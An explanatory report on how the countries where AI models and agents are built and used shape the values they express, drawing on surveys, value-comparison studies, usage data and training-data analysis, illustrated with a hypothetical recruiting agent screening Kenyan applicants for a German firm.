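# Whose values AI agents carry: the influence of where they are built and where they are used

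## What it means for an agent to carry values, and where agents are built and used

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company's database, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human involvement. Companies in the United States and China build most of the prominent agents, and organisations all over the world use them. Some of their work involves choices on which people disagree, often along national lines, such as how much weight to give family duty or whether to question a superior's instruction. An agent that makes such a choice acts on some assumption about what matters, and the source of that assumption is usually not obvious. It could be the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, the law where its developer works, the instructions of the firm that uses it, or the language of the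 request.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a stretch of text. What it learns in training is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. The organisation that trains a model, called its developer, does so in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Afterwards it can continue almost any document but is poor at doing what someone asks. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant or agent by giving it examples of good answers, writing down principles for it, and collecting verdicts from raters, people it pays or asks to judge which of a model's answers is better.

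Outsiders can rarely inspect either stage. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing how much data they used to train several of their largest models. Much of what outsiders know about a model's values therefore comes from watching its behaviour.

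Few organisations go through both stages themselves. Most build their product on an existing model, called a base model, and how much of it they can change depends on the kind of access they have. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the two main kinds in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026). A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, runs on its developer's servers. Customers pay to connect, and the developer controls how far they can customise it. With an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them. The usual way to alter them is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. It is cheap enough that a small company can adapt a model to a local language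 without building one from scratch.

Two more layers sit on top of the model. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before any request from a user. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again. The harness turns a chatbot into an agent, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets practical criteria for that distinction. To count as an agent in the index, a system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose which tools to use, and be able to change things on a computer rather than only converse. It must also cope with vague instructions and with tasks it was not set up for.

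A hypothetical German firm hiring in Kenya receives more applications than its staff can read, so it sets up a recruiting agent. The harness connects the agent to the applications inbox, the personnel database and an email account, and the firm's system prompt describes the job and asks for a shortlist. The underlying model comes from a third country, either the United States or China. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. The case is realistic, since 11 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogue are advertised for automating business functions such as personnel, sales and support.

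Nobody oversees the whole of such an arrangement. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, an agent builder from the US software company HubSpot, whose business customers fill in fields in a ready-made prompt. HubSpot cannot foresee every way a customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the OpenAI model that runs it. If the recruiting agent favoured one sort of applicant, the German firm would have trouble finding out which layer the preference came from.

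### What counts as a value

In this report, a value is any consideration of what is good, right or important that influences what a model says or does. The word implies nothing about inner experience. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, similarly treats a value as a "normative consideration" that appears to guide a response, judged from the response alone. When a student asks for career advice, for instance, the answer has to favour a secure income, personal fulfilment, the family's expectations or some mixture of these, and that choice shows the model's values even if the model never names them.

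Huang and colleagues took 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for interpretation rather than plain fact. They then had a Claude model label the values on display, which produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three quarters of the labels, including "filial piety" and "national security", each appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

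One weakness of the method that matters for questions of culture is that Claude might not recognise an assumption as a value if the conversation it is labelling shares that assumption, as can happen when both come out of similar training. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with the labels in 98.8% of cases, but this is better evidence that the labels Claude assigned are right than that it didn't miss any.

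Huang and colleagues also found that the values expressed varied with the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up when people wanted relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about disputed events. It would therefore be rash to infer the recruiting agent's values from how the same model behaves in chat. The agent may use no moral language at all, but its values will show in which applicants get interviews.

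Discussions of whose values a model has tend to mix up three things, all of which could come up when an agent screens job applicants. The broadest is moral outlook, which includes attitudes to family, religion and authority. The World Values Survey has asked people about such attitudes in some 100 countries since 1981. Suppose an applicant left a job for two years to nurse a parent. The agent can treat the gap as a weakness or as a sign of good character, and the system prompt won't settle which unless the firm thought to mention such gaps.

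Positions on national politics are narrower and concern particular governments, leaders, borders and events. Another applicant has a degree from a university in Taipei, and the database has a compulsory field for the country of study. Whatever the agent enters is a position on the status of Taiwan, though probably no one at the firm will notice. A model that tends to endorse one government's official positions in such cases has a pro-government lean.

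An agent also has habits of conduct, meaning what it does when its instructions don't cover a case. Suppose a third applicant gives a Kenyan school-leaving grade, and the form requires a German one. The agent could ask the applicant, assume a conversion, or leave the field blank and pass the case to a person. This choice seems technical, but it determines who suffers from a mistake and whether the applicant gets a say. It may well matter more to the people affected than the model's opinions on religion.

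There is no good reason to expect a model's moral outlook, its political positions and its behaviour as an agent to vary together. A model could give very secular, individualist answers about family life and still repeat a government's line on a border. A Chinese model's avoidance of a question about Taiwan is no evidence of how it will treat the two years someone spent nursing a parent. A questionnaire on moral outlook is also poor evidence of which people an agent will email and which it will make guesses about.

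### Which country is meant

"Where the agent comes from" is similarly ambiguous. The recruiting agent's developer is in the United States or China, its deployer is in Germany, and the people it affects are in Kenya. The text and ratings used to train the model may come from other places, since an American company can train on text from the whole web and hire raters on another continent. An experiment that compares American with Chinese models varies the developer's country but also much of the text, the raters and the law, so it cannot by itself show which of these caused a difference between the models.

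Even the developer's country depends partly on the rule used to assign it. Staufer and colleagues use the country where a company is incorporated. Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country in which at least one of the accompanying paper's authors has an institution, so a single model can be counted twice. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open-weight models, uses the headquarters of the releasing organisation and calls this an imperfect proxy. The agent Manus is assigned to the Cayman Islands under the incorporation rule, although that location presumably has little influence on how it behaves.

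### Who builds agents and models

With that caution, agent development is clearly concentrated in the US and China. Of the 30 agents in the latest AI Agent Index, which describes the market as of 31 December 2025, 21 come from US companies and 5 from Chinese ones. The other four are Manus, the Norwegian company Opera's browser agent, and two German products, from SAP and n8n.

The Index covers only prominent, general-purpose agents, so it would exclude an agent that only screens job applicants. To qualify, a product needed heavy search traffic, a large following among programmers, or a developer that was either worth at least a billion dollars or a member of one of several industry safety groups. Staufer and colleagues estimated search traffic from Google, which few people in mainland China use. This may have excluded some Chinese products, although the team consulted two experts on the Chinese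 market to reduce that risk.

The concentration is greater among the underlying models. Staufer and colleagues write that nearly all the agents rely on three American model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. This holds outside China, but they also report that the Chinese developers run their own models. The country an agent comes from is therefore a weak guide to where its model comes from. If the German firm bought its recruiting agent from a German supplier, the model would most likely still be American. The model might also change, because nine of the 30 agents let the customer switch between suppliers' models, and a switch could change how the agent judges applicants without changing anything on the screen.

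The same two countries also lead in the number of notable models. Stanford HAI attributes 50 notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea, with one each for France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Three companies, OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11), account for over two fifths of the year's total. The research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation, so the list does not include every model, and it does not measure how many people use each one.

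### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

Which models people use has changed fast, mostly among those with open weights. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads against 723 million for American models. The gap has grown since. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade promotion council, cites Hugging Face's count of about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026 up to August.

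Downloads are a crude measure because every request for the file counts. Automated tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly add many downloads, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one. The number of derivatives, which are models made by altering another model, is closer to what matters for values, since each is a product or experiment that starts from the parent's training. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in the summer of 2026, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research. Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share of new derivatives at 70% in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

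OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of competing models, publishes how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model processes. Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, their 29th week in a row in the lead, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). For an earlier week, in October, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones, out of a total of 172 trillion. More than a third of that total is not assigned to either country, so it is safer to say that Chinese models handled about half of all the traffic, and American models may have handled well over 18.97 trillion tokens.

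OpenRouter also handles only a small share of AI use. According to *State of AI*, a study by the US investment firm a16z, OpenAI's own service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, while OpenRouter handled more than 1 trillion a day towards the end of that year. OpenRouter has grown enormously since, but People's Daily puts use inside China alone at over 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly three times what OpenRouter handled in that whole October week. Its customers are developers who watch prices and can change models easily, so cheap models should do best there.

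People who use chatbots directly, by contrast, mostly chose American services, at least in 2025. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, estimated from web traffic that American services received about 93% of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025. Chinese services had passed 20% in only 11 countries. These data are more than a year old and exclude use of the models inside other companies' products. They are compatible with the developer figures, since the public could mostly talk to American models while developers increasingly built on Chinese ones. The developers' choice is the one that matters for agents. The best-known commercial agents run on closed American models, and the many small, custom-built agents that no index lists are probably moving towards Chinese open-weight models.

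Kenya shows why the recruiting agent's model could plausibly come from either country. Michael Michie, who runs an AI company there, says in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) that most of his clients choose Chinese models because they cost less and need fewer of the specialised chips that are scarce there. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in the story, but Munga, writing for an American think tank, describes the same shift among African developers, for much the same reasons. She adds that they are drawn to what China offers rather than to China itself, and would switch to a better product.

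An agent can affect people who never chose to use it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, against 15.4% in the Global South. Its figure for Kenya is 8.7%, according to the news site iAfrica. These are modelled estimates from Microsoft's own products, so the decimals are unreliable. Even if the true figure for Kenya were double, most of the applicants in the German firm's inbox might never have used such a system.

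## How models' answers compare with those of people in different countries

To find out whose outlook a model shares, researchers usually give it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. They ask each question many times, since the model's answers can vary, and compare the results with those of national samples. If the model behind the recruiting agent mostly answered as Americans do and rarely as Kenyans do, that would be a reason to look more closely at how the agent treats Kenyan applicants. The method is inexpensive and produces numbers, and researchers have used it far more than any other. But the results depend heavily on which questions they choose and how they calculate similarity.

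### The questionnaires

These comparisons most often use questions from the World Values Survey. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), the survey's latest wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population. In one block of 19 questions, respondents rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

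Much of the survey's fame comes from a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who reduced people's answers to two scores. The first runs from traditional values, with religion at the centre, to secular ones. The second runs from survival values, which put basic and collective needs first, to self-expression values, which put individual choice first. A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' scores, and a researcher can plot a model in the same way. The map shows which countries a model falls near, but neighbours on the map may still differ on many things that the two scores leave out.

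The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, or MFQ-2, is shorter and covers only moral intuitions. People rate how well 36 statements describe them, from 1 to 5. Six statements cover each of six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. One of the loyalty statements is that children should learn to be loyal to their country.

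### Three measures of similarity

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, assembled a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions called GlobalOpinionQA. The World Values Survey contributed 353 of them and the Pew Research Center's international opinion polls the rest. For each question the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to every option, and set it beside the share of a country's respondents who chose that option. They defined similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two:

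$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$, $q_i$ is the share of the country's respondents who chose it, and $m_i$ is the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions).

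Suppose a model splits 80/20 on a yes-or-no question and a country splits 70/30. The average is 75/25, which is close to both splits. The quantity under the square root is 0.0097 and its root is 0.098, so the similarity is 1 − 0.098, or about 0.90. If the country splits 30/70 instead, the average is 55/45, the quantity under the root is 0.191, and the similarity drops to 0.56. A country's overall score is the mean similarity across all the questions its people answered.

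This measure ignores the order of the options. If a model always picks "agree" and everyone in a country picks "agree strongly", the similarity is 0, the same as if everyone had picked "disagree strongly". Liu and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On a four-point scale, the same model would score 0.67 if everyone picked "agree strongly" and 0.33 if everyone picked "disagree strongly".

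*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares priorities instead. It rescales each person's and each model's ratings to have an average of zero and the same spread, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists being compared, which after rescaling equals an ordinary correlation. Someone who rates three actions 2, 4 and 6 therefore counts as identical to someone who rates them 5, 7 and 9. This removes national habits of giving high or low marks, as intended, but also any real difference in how strict people are overall. Because the three measures capture different things, we can't use a 0.9 from one study and a 0.4 from another to judge which model is closer to its human sample.

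### Chinese models and American moral views

The first studies found that models leaned towards the West. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues tested a single Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. According to Haslett and colleagues, *Which Humans?*, by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, found the same year that GPT models answered the World Values Survey more like people from countries culturally similar to the United States.

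Even when a model's answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of people elsewhere, they did not represent Americans well. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy, while the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. About 31% of Americans and a similar share of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, an answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.8%. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) also found a mismatch between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American.

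Nearly all of this evidence came from American models, so the tilt could have reflected where the models were built, and Chinese models could have tilted the other way. An early comparison by Xuelin Liu and colleagues (2024) suggested this, since GPT-3.5 and Gemini gave individualist answers while two Chinese models gave collectivist ones. However, Haslett and colleagues point out that it compared the models with only one group of people, 30 Chinese university students, and used them as a stand-in for Westerners.

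Haslett and colleagues tested ten American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4, and ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Each model answered the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey 20 times in each of six conditions: in English or Chinese, with a system prompt that gave the model American nationality, Chinese nationality or no specified nationality. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants for the MFQ-2, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants for the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey comparison used only the 19 questions about justifiable actions.

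All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese participants was on average 0.30 lower than to American participants. This gap was about 0.03 narrower for Chinese models than for American ones (roughly 0.285 against 0.315). On the MFQ-2, the gap was smaller, at about 0.175, and the model's origin had no detectable effect on it. The researchers compared Chinese participants with answers the models gave in Chinese, so English wording can't explain these gaps.

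Prompting changed the models' answers more than their country of origin did. On the World Values Survey, a model's similarity to a participant rose by 0.042 when the language of the questions matched the participant's nationality, by 0.038 when the persona matched it, and by 0.008 when the model's country of origin did. Haslett and colleagues describe the mitigation as slight, which may understate it a little. When a model's answers become more similar to those of Chinese participants, they also become less similar to those of Americans, so the gap between the two similarities narrows by about twice these amounts. Language and persona together would narrow it by perhaps 0.16, but the models would still be closer to Americans on average.

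A few topics account for much of the gap. Americans and the models considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and benefit fraud less justifiable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more permissive on homosexuality than the American ones. On the MFQ-2, care was the main source of the gap. Americans and the models rated statements about preventing harm higher than any others, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings.

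The MFQ-2 result is harder to interpret because the Chinese participants' average ratings matched individual Americans slightly better than they matched individual Chinese participants. Perhaps the Chinese participants differed more among themselves, in which case any fixed set of answers would fit them less well. But Haslett and colleagues found that each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the average Chinese ratings did, so this effect can't account for the whole gap. The World Values Survey data don't have this problem.

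Other teams have found the same thing with different questions and measures. Liu and colleagues had models give percentages for each option in 144 World Values Survey questions. When the questions were in English, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for similarity to American opinion and 0.82 for similarity to Chinese opinion. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.83 for China, so the American model was slightly closer to Chinese opinion than the Chinese model was. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave five American and five Chinese models a 24-question survey of cultural values by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Both groups represented American culture better than Chinese culture, and the Chinese models represented American culture better than the American models did. This evidence is less direct because the researchers told each model to play an average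 person from a given country, which tests its ability to imitate as well as its default behavior.

Together, these studies make it fairly unlikely that a Chinese developer's model has a typically Chinese outlook on family, sex and punishment. They don't establish why, but Haslett and colleagues suggest it is because English text and American training methods predominate, and possibly because some Chinese developers trained their models on the output of American ones.

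### Judgments of political figures

For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 people rather than answer a questionnaire. The people all had some political relevance, and included politicians, activists, soldiers and writers chosen from a database of prominent figures on Wikipedia. The request did not indicate that the researchers were interested in opinions. In a new conversation, the researchers showed each model its own description and asked how favourably it portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. They repeated this in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations as each model supports. Each person also had tags for political positions, such as sympathy or hostility towards the European Union, so the researchers could average the scores of everyone with the same tag.

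The developer's region did make a difference in this test. Western models described people associated with equality, minorities and human rights relatively favourably, and Chinese models were especially negative about critics of the Chinese state. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, but there were only two, both fairly small. American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The people the Chinese models described more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

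That last comparison changes the language along with the developer, so it probably exaggerates the developer's influence. The regional averages have the same problem to a lesser degree, because four of the twelve model-and-language combinations from China used Chinese, compared with only about one in nine of those from the West. Each model also rates its own descriptions, so a score depends on both the tone of the description and how the model interprets tone. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that language and region are hard to separate and that they did not try to identify causes. Tijl De Bie, the senior author, told the news site PsyPost that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). He thinks they could still matter because so many people will use the models.

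This seems to contradict the finding that all models answer like Americans. The difference probably arises because the two teams measured different kinds of value. Haslett and colleagues asked about moral outlook, using 19 questions that name no particular state or leader. They could not have used the survey's questions about political regimes, because those have no answers from Chinese participants. Buyl and colleagues asked about people whom governments praise or condemn. A Chinese developer has much more reason to care how its model describes a Hong Kong dissident than how it answers questions about divorce. The age of the models is unlikely to explain the difference, since four models appear in both studies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Baichuan2-13B.

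Another difference is that Haslett and colleagues compared models with people, while Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another after subtracting whatever the models had in common. A tilt shared by all the models would dominate the comparison with people, but the subtraction would remove it. Every model could therefore be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still differ from the others along national lines. The 0.03 interaction in the World Values Survey data may be a faint sign of such national differences. But I don't think the choice of comparison explains the whole difference between the teams' results, because the Chinese models were the more permissive ones on homosexuality.

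If the recruiting agent runs on a Chinese model, it could therefore treat a divorce much as an American would, and a degree from Taipei much as the Chinese government would.

### Differences between models from the same country

Models built in the same country can differ even in their political judgments. Among American models working in English, Buyl and colleagues found Google's Gemini the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured central planning, while Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Wenxiaoyan and Qwen differ because Baidu serves the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well in international rankings.

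In the summer of 2026, *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey and plotted them on the two-axis map, under the title "Godless hippies". According to a commentary by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), most of them fell in the secular corner of the self-expression half, far from most countries. The models also differed widely from one another, but the differences did not follow the developers' countries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together at the far end of self-expression. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 almost coincided, but R1 was far from the same company's later V4 Flash.

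Tunguz concludes that the choices a company makes in training matter more than which company it is. An opinion piece in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *数码镜像中的权力与偏见* (耿, 2026), draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same test, attributing each model's character to the culture, ideology and censorship behind its training data. The models' positions on the map can't settle this disagreement, because they don't show what caused them. But the distance between the two DeepSeek models is evidence against any simple theory that a model's country of origin determines its outlook, since both come from the same company and country.

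*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of human answers. It compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times in English, took its most frequent answer and measured how far that was from each respondent's answer on the scale. A score of 1 means that a model and a person gave the same answer to every question.

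| Model | Developer's country | Average similarity to respondents | Refusals | Questions with the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 0.581 | 4.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 0.591 | 12.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 0.745 | 20.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0.703 | 8.5% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 0.699 | 19.5% | 52.2% |
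| DeepSeek V4 | China | 0.608 | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.611 | 1.7% | 28.3% |
| Mistral Large | France | 0.708 | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high effort | France | 0.584 | 11.2% | 35.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium effort | France | 0.581 | 9.5% | 32.1% |

OpenAI's models score slightly below those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Anthropic's score well above both, so the two American companies are further apart than OpenAI and DeepSeek are. Mistral, the only European developer in the group, has models near the top and at the bottom. Part of this comes from the scoring. Wightman and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to choose the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, an answer of 5 is never more than five points from anyone's answer, while an answer of 0 or 10 can be ten points away. A model may therefore score high because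 it chooses middle answers rather than because its answers match people's opinions.

### Refusals, forced answers and wording

Models refuse to answer some survey questions, often those on controversial topics. Five of the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested declined at least one World Values Survey question, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts. The main comparison on that survey therefore covers only the other 15 models, seven American and eight Chinese. Most of the excluded models did answer when given a national persona, and the results were much the same. Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions because at least one model would not answer them, and most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions. Such comparisons therefore lose some of the questions on which national differences might be greatest.

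A model that does answer may do so only because the researchers insist. Haslett and colleagues told their models to respond with nothing but a number. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that people rarely use AI systems this way, and that a forced choice from a fixed list is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. When the model that Durmus and colleagues tested could explain its answer on sex outside marriage, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that it had no personal beliefs on such issues, a caveat that a bare number would have left out.

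Small changes in wording or in the order of the options can also alter the answer, which is one reason Buyl and colleagues asked for descriptions instead. Asking the same question 20 times measures only how much a model varies under one wording. That variation is sometimes large. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer in all 20 attempts on just 15% of the European questions. It is better to vary the wording on purpose. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 versions of every statement. Larger models still came out further towards the libertarian left, so at least that tendency does not depend on one wording.

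An awkward phrase in a survey would probably affect American and Chinese models in similar ways, so the models' sensitivity to wording casts more doubt on the claim that they resemble Americans than on the claim that they resemble one another.

Models may also have been trained on the survey questions. The World Values Survey is decades old, and its questions, results and even studies of how models answer it are widely available online. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly for this reason, although that survey is also public and has been running since 2002. Researchers at Anthropic have instead studied real conversations, as in the study of Claude's values described earlier. In later work, they condensed the thousands of values from that study into a few axes to compare models and languages. Real conversations are closer to ordinary use, but they lack the main advantage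 of a survey, which is that thousands of people have answered the same questions.

### What national averages hide

Most of these studies treat a country as a single respondent. Durmus and colleagues admit that averaging a country's answers hides how much its people disagree, and call it a necessary simplification. Averaging also makes a model that gives middling answers seem to match any country whose average is close to the world's. India was the best match by simple distance for the models that Sukiennik and colleagues tested, but only because Indian scores lie near the global average. The models' answers tended towards that average whichever country they were supposed to represent.

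Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country. A high ratio means that the models reproduced something distinctive about that country. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany, 1.02 for India and 0.87 for China. Liu and colleagues made a similar check by comparing each country's answers with the average of all countries' answers. DeepSeek-R1's answers were close to those of Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the human average was closer. For the United States, the model and the human average were about equally close.

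The human answers may not be fully comparable either. Wightman and colleagues cite José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016), who found that the value scales of the World Values Survey do not measure the same thing everywhere outside rich, established democracies. If a question means something different in Egypt than in the United States, a model's low score for Egypt could be due partly to the question.

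Within European countries, Wightman and colleagues found that models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated, less religious and in white-collar jobs. People who lived comfortably on their household income had agreement scores 0.0385 higher than those who found it hardest to get by. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group. Women scored about 0.01 higher than men. The German firm's recruiting agent might therefore give answers closer to the views of the managers who bought it than to those of the firm's cleaners, though both groups are German.

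Nationality matters too. The difference between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was 0.09, wider than the gap within any social category. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the national samples to have roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and the other characteristics, so differences in social makeup explain little of them. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well individuals matched a model, at least as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%, depending on the model. More than half of the variation was therefore among people from the same country and of similar social position.

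How much country matters also depends on which questions are asked. Twenty-one of them describe an imaginary person, such as one who values tradition or adventure, and ask how much the respondent is like that person. On these, country mattered much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, though this was not true of Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions, which includes attitudes to public issues, reflects a country's political climate and media. They also warn that two people can share abstract values and want opposite things in practice. Agents make practical decisions, so a close match on the abstract questions is weak evidence that an agent will decide as the people affected would want.

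## How training text carries a society's views into a model

One possible reason Chinese models give fairly American answers to moral questions is that they were trained on much of the same English text as American models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so an opinion that recurs in the training text makes similar wording more likely in the model's answers, even if nobody intends it. Which opinions recur depends on who publishes, which pages a crawler fetches, and which of those pages survive filtering.

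### From the web to the training set

Publishing online requires an internet connection, some money and the ability to write, and these are very unequally distributed. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* that 98% of people in Norway had internet access in 2019, compared with 8% in Burundi.

English is the most common language on the web, but its lead is much larger by number of websites than by number of pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages instead and estimates that about 20% are in English and 19% in Chinese. OBDILCI's figure for Chinese drops below 3% on the most visited sites.

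Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. According to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), its crawler samples addresses roughly at random each month from a large database, which staff built from a defunct search engine, site maps and known domains. It fetches the sampled pages without following their links. Common Crawl says the crawler also obeys publishers' opt-out instructions and avoids overloading any one server, so prominent sites tend to be underrepresented.

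One of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls contains about 2.7 billion pages. Common Crawl reports that 55% of the addresses have generic endings such as .com, which don't identify a region. The language of training text is therefore much better documented than its country of origin, and an English page may come from Lagos or Chicago. Volunteers are trying to widen the range of languages. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, reports that 67 people have contributed over 4,700 addresses in languages other than English. This is very few compared with 2.7 billion, but each address can be used to find more.

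Dataset builders then discard broken pages, duplicates and text in languages their software can't identify. *MADLAD-400*, a dataset in 419 languages, comes in a noisy version and a more filtered one, because heavy filtering also removes usable text. These filters mostly test whether text is clean, so official news items, which are usually fluent, complete and free to read, should pass easily.

### Why the language of the question matters

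A model processes text as tokens, and Chinese and English share few of them. When a model answers a question in Chinese, it therefore relies more on associations it formed from Chinese text. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research which found that some weights matter mainly for particular groups of languages, and that a model's factual answers agree more between languages with overlapping vocabulary.

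Models only partly separate what they learn in different languages. Because English dominates most training sets, models also seem to use it internally to connect other languages. This may be why a model answering in Chinese can treat divorce much as an American would. The same model can still praise Chinese leaders more in Chinese than in English, possibly because there is a large body of Chinese text about them with a consistent message.

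### Chinese state text in training data

Waight and colleagues ran six studies tracking that text into models. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both collections with about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Among pairs just above the threshold for a match, one research assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and another in 95%.

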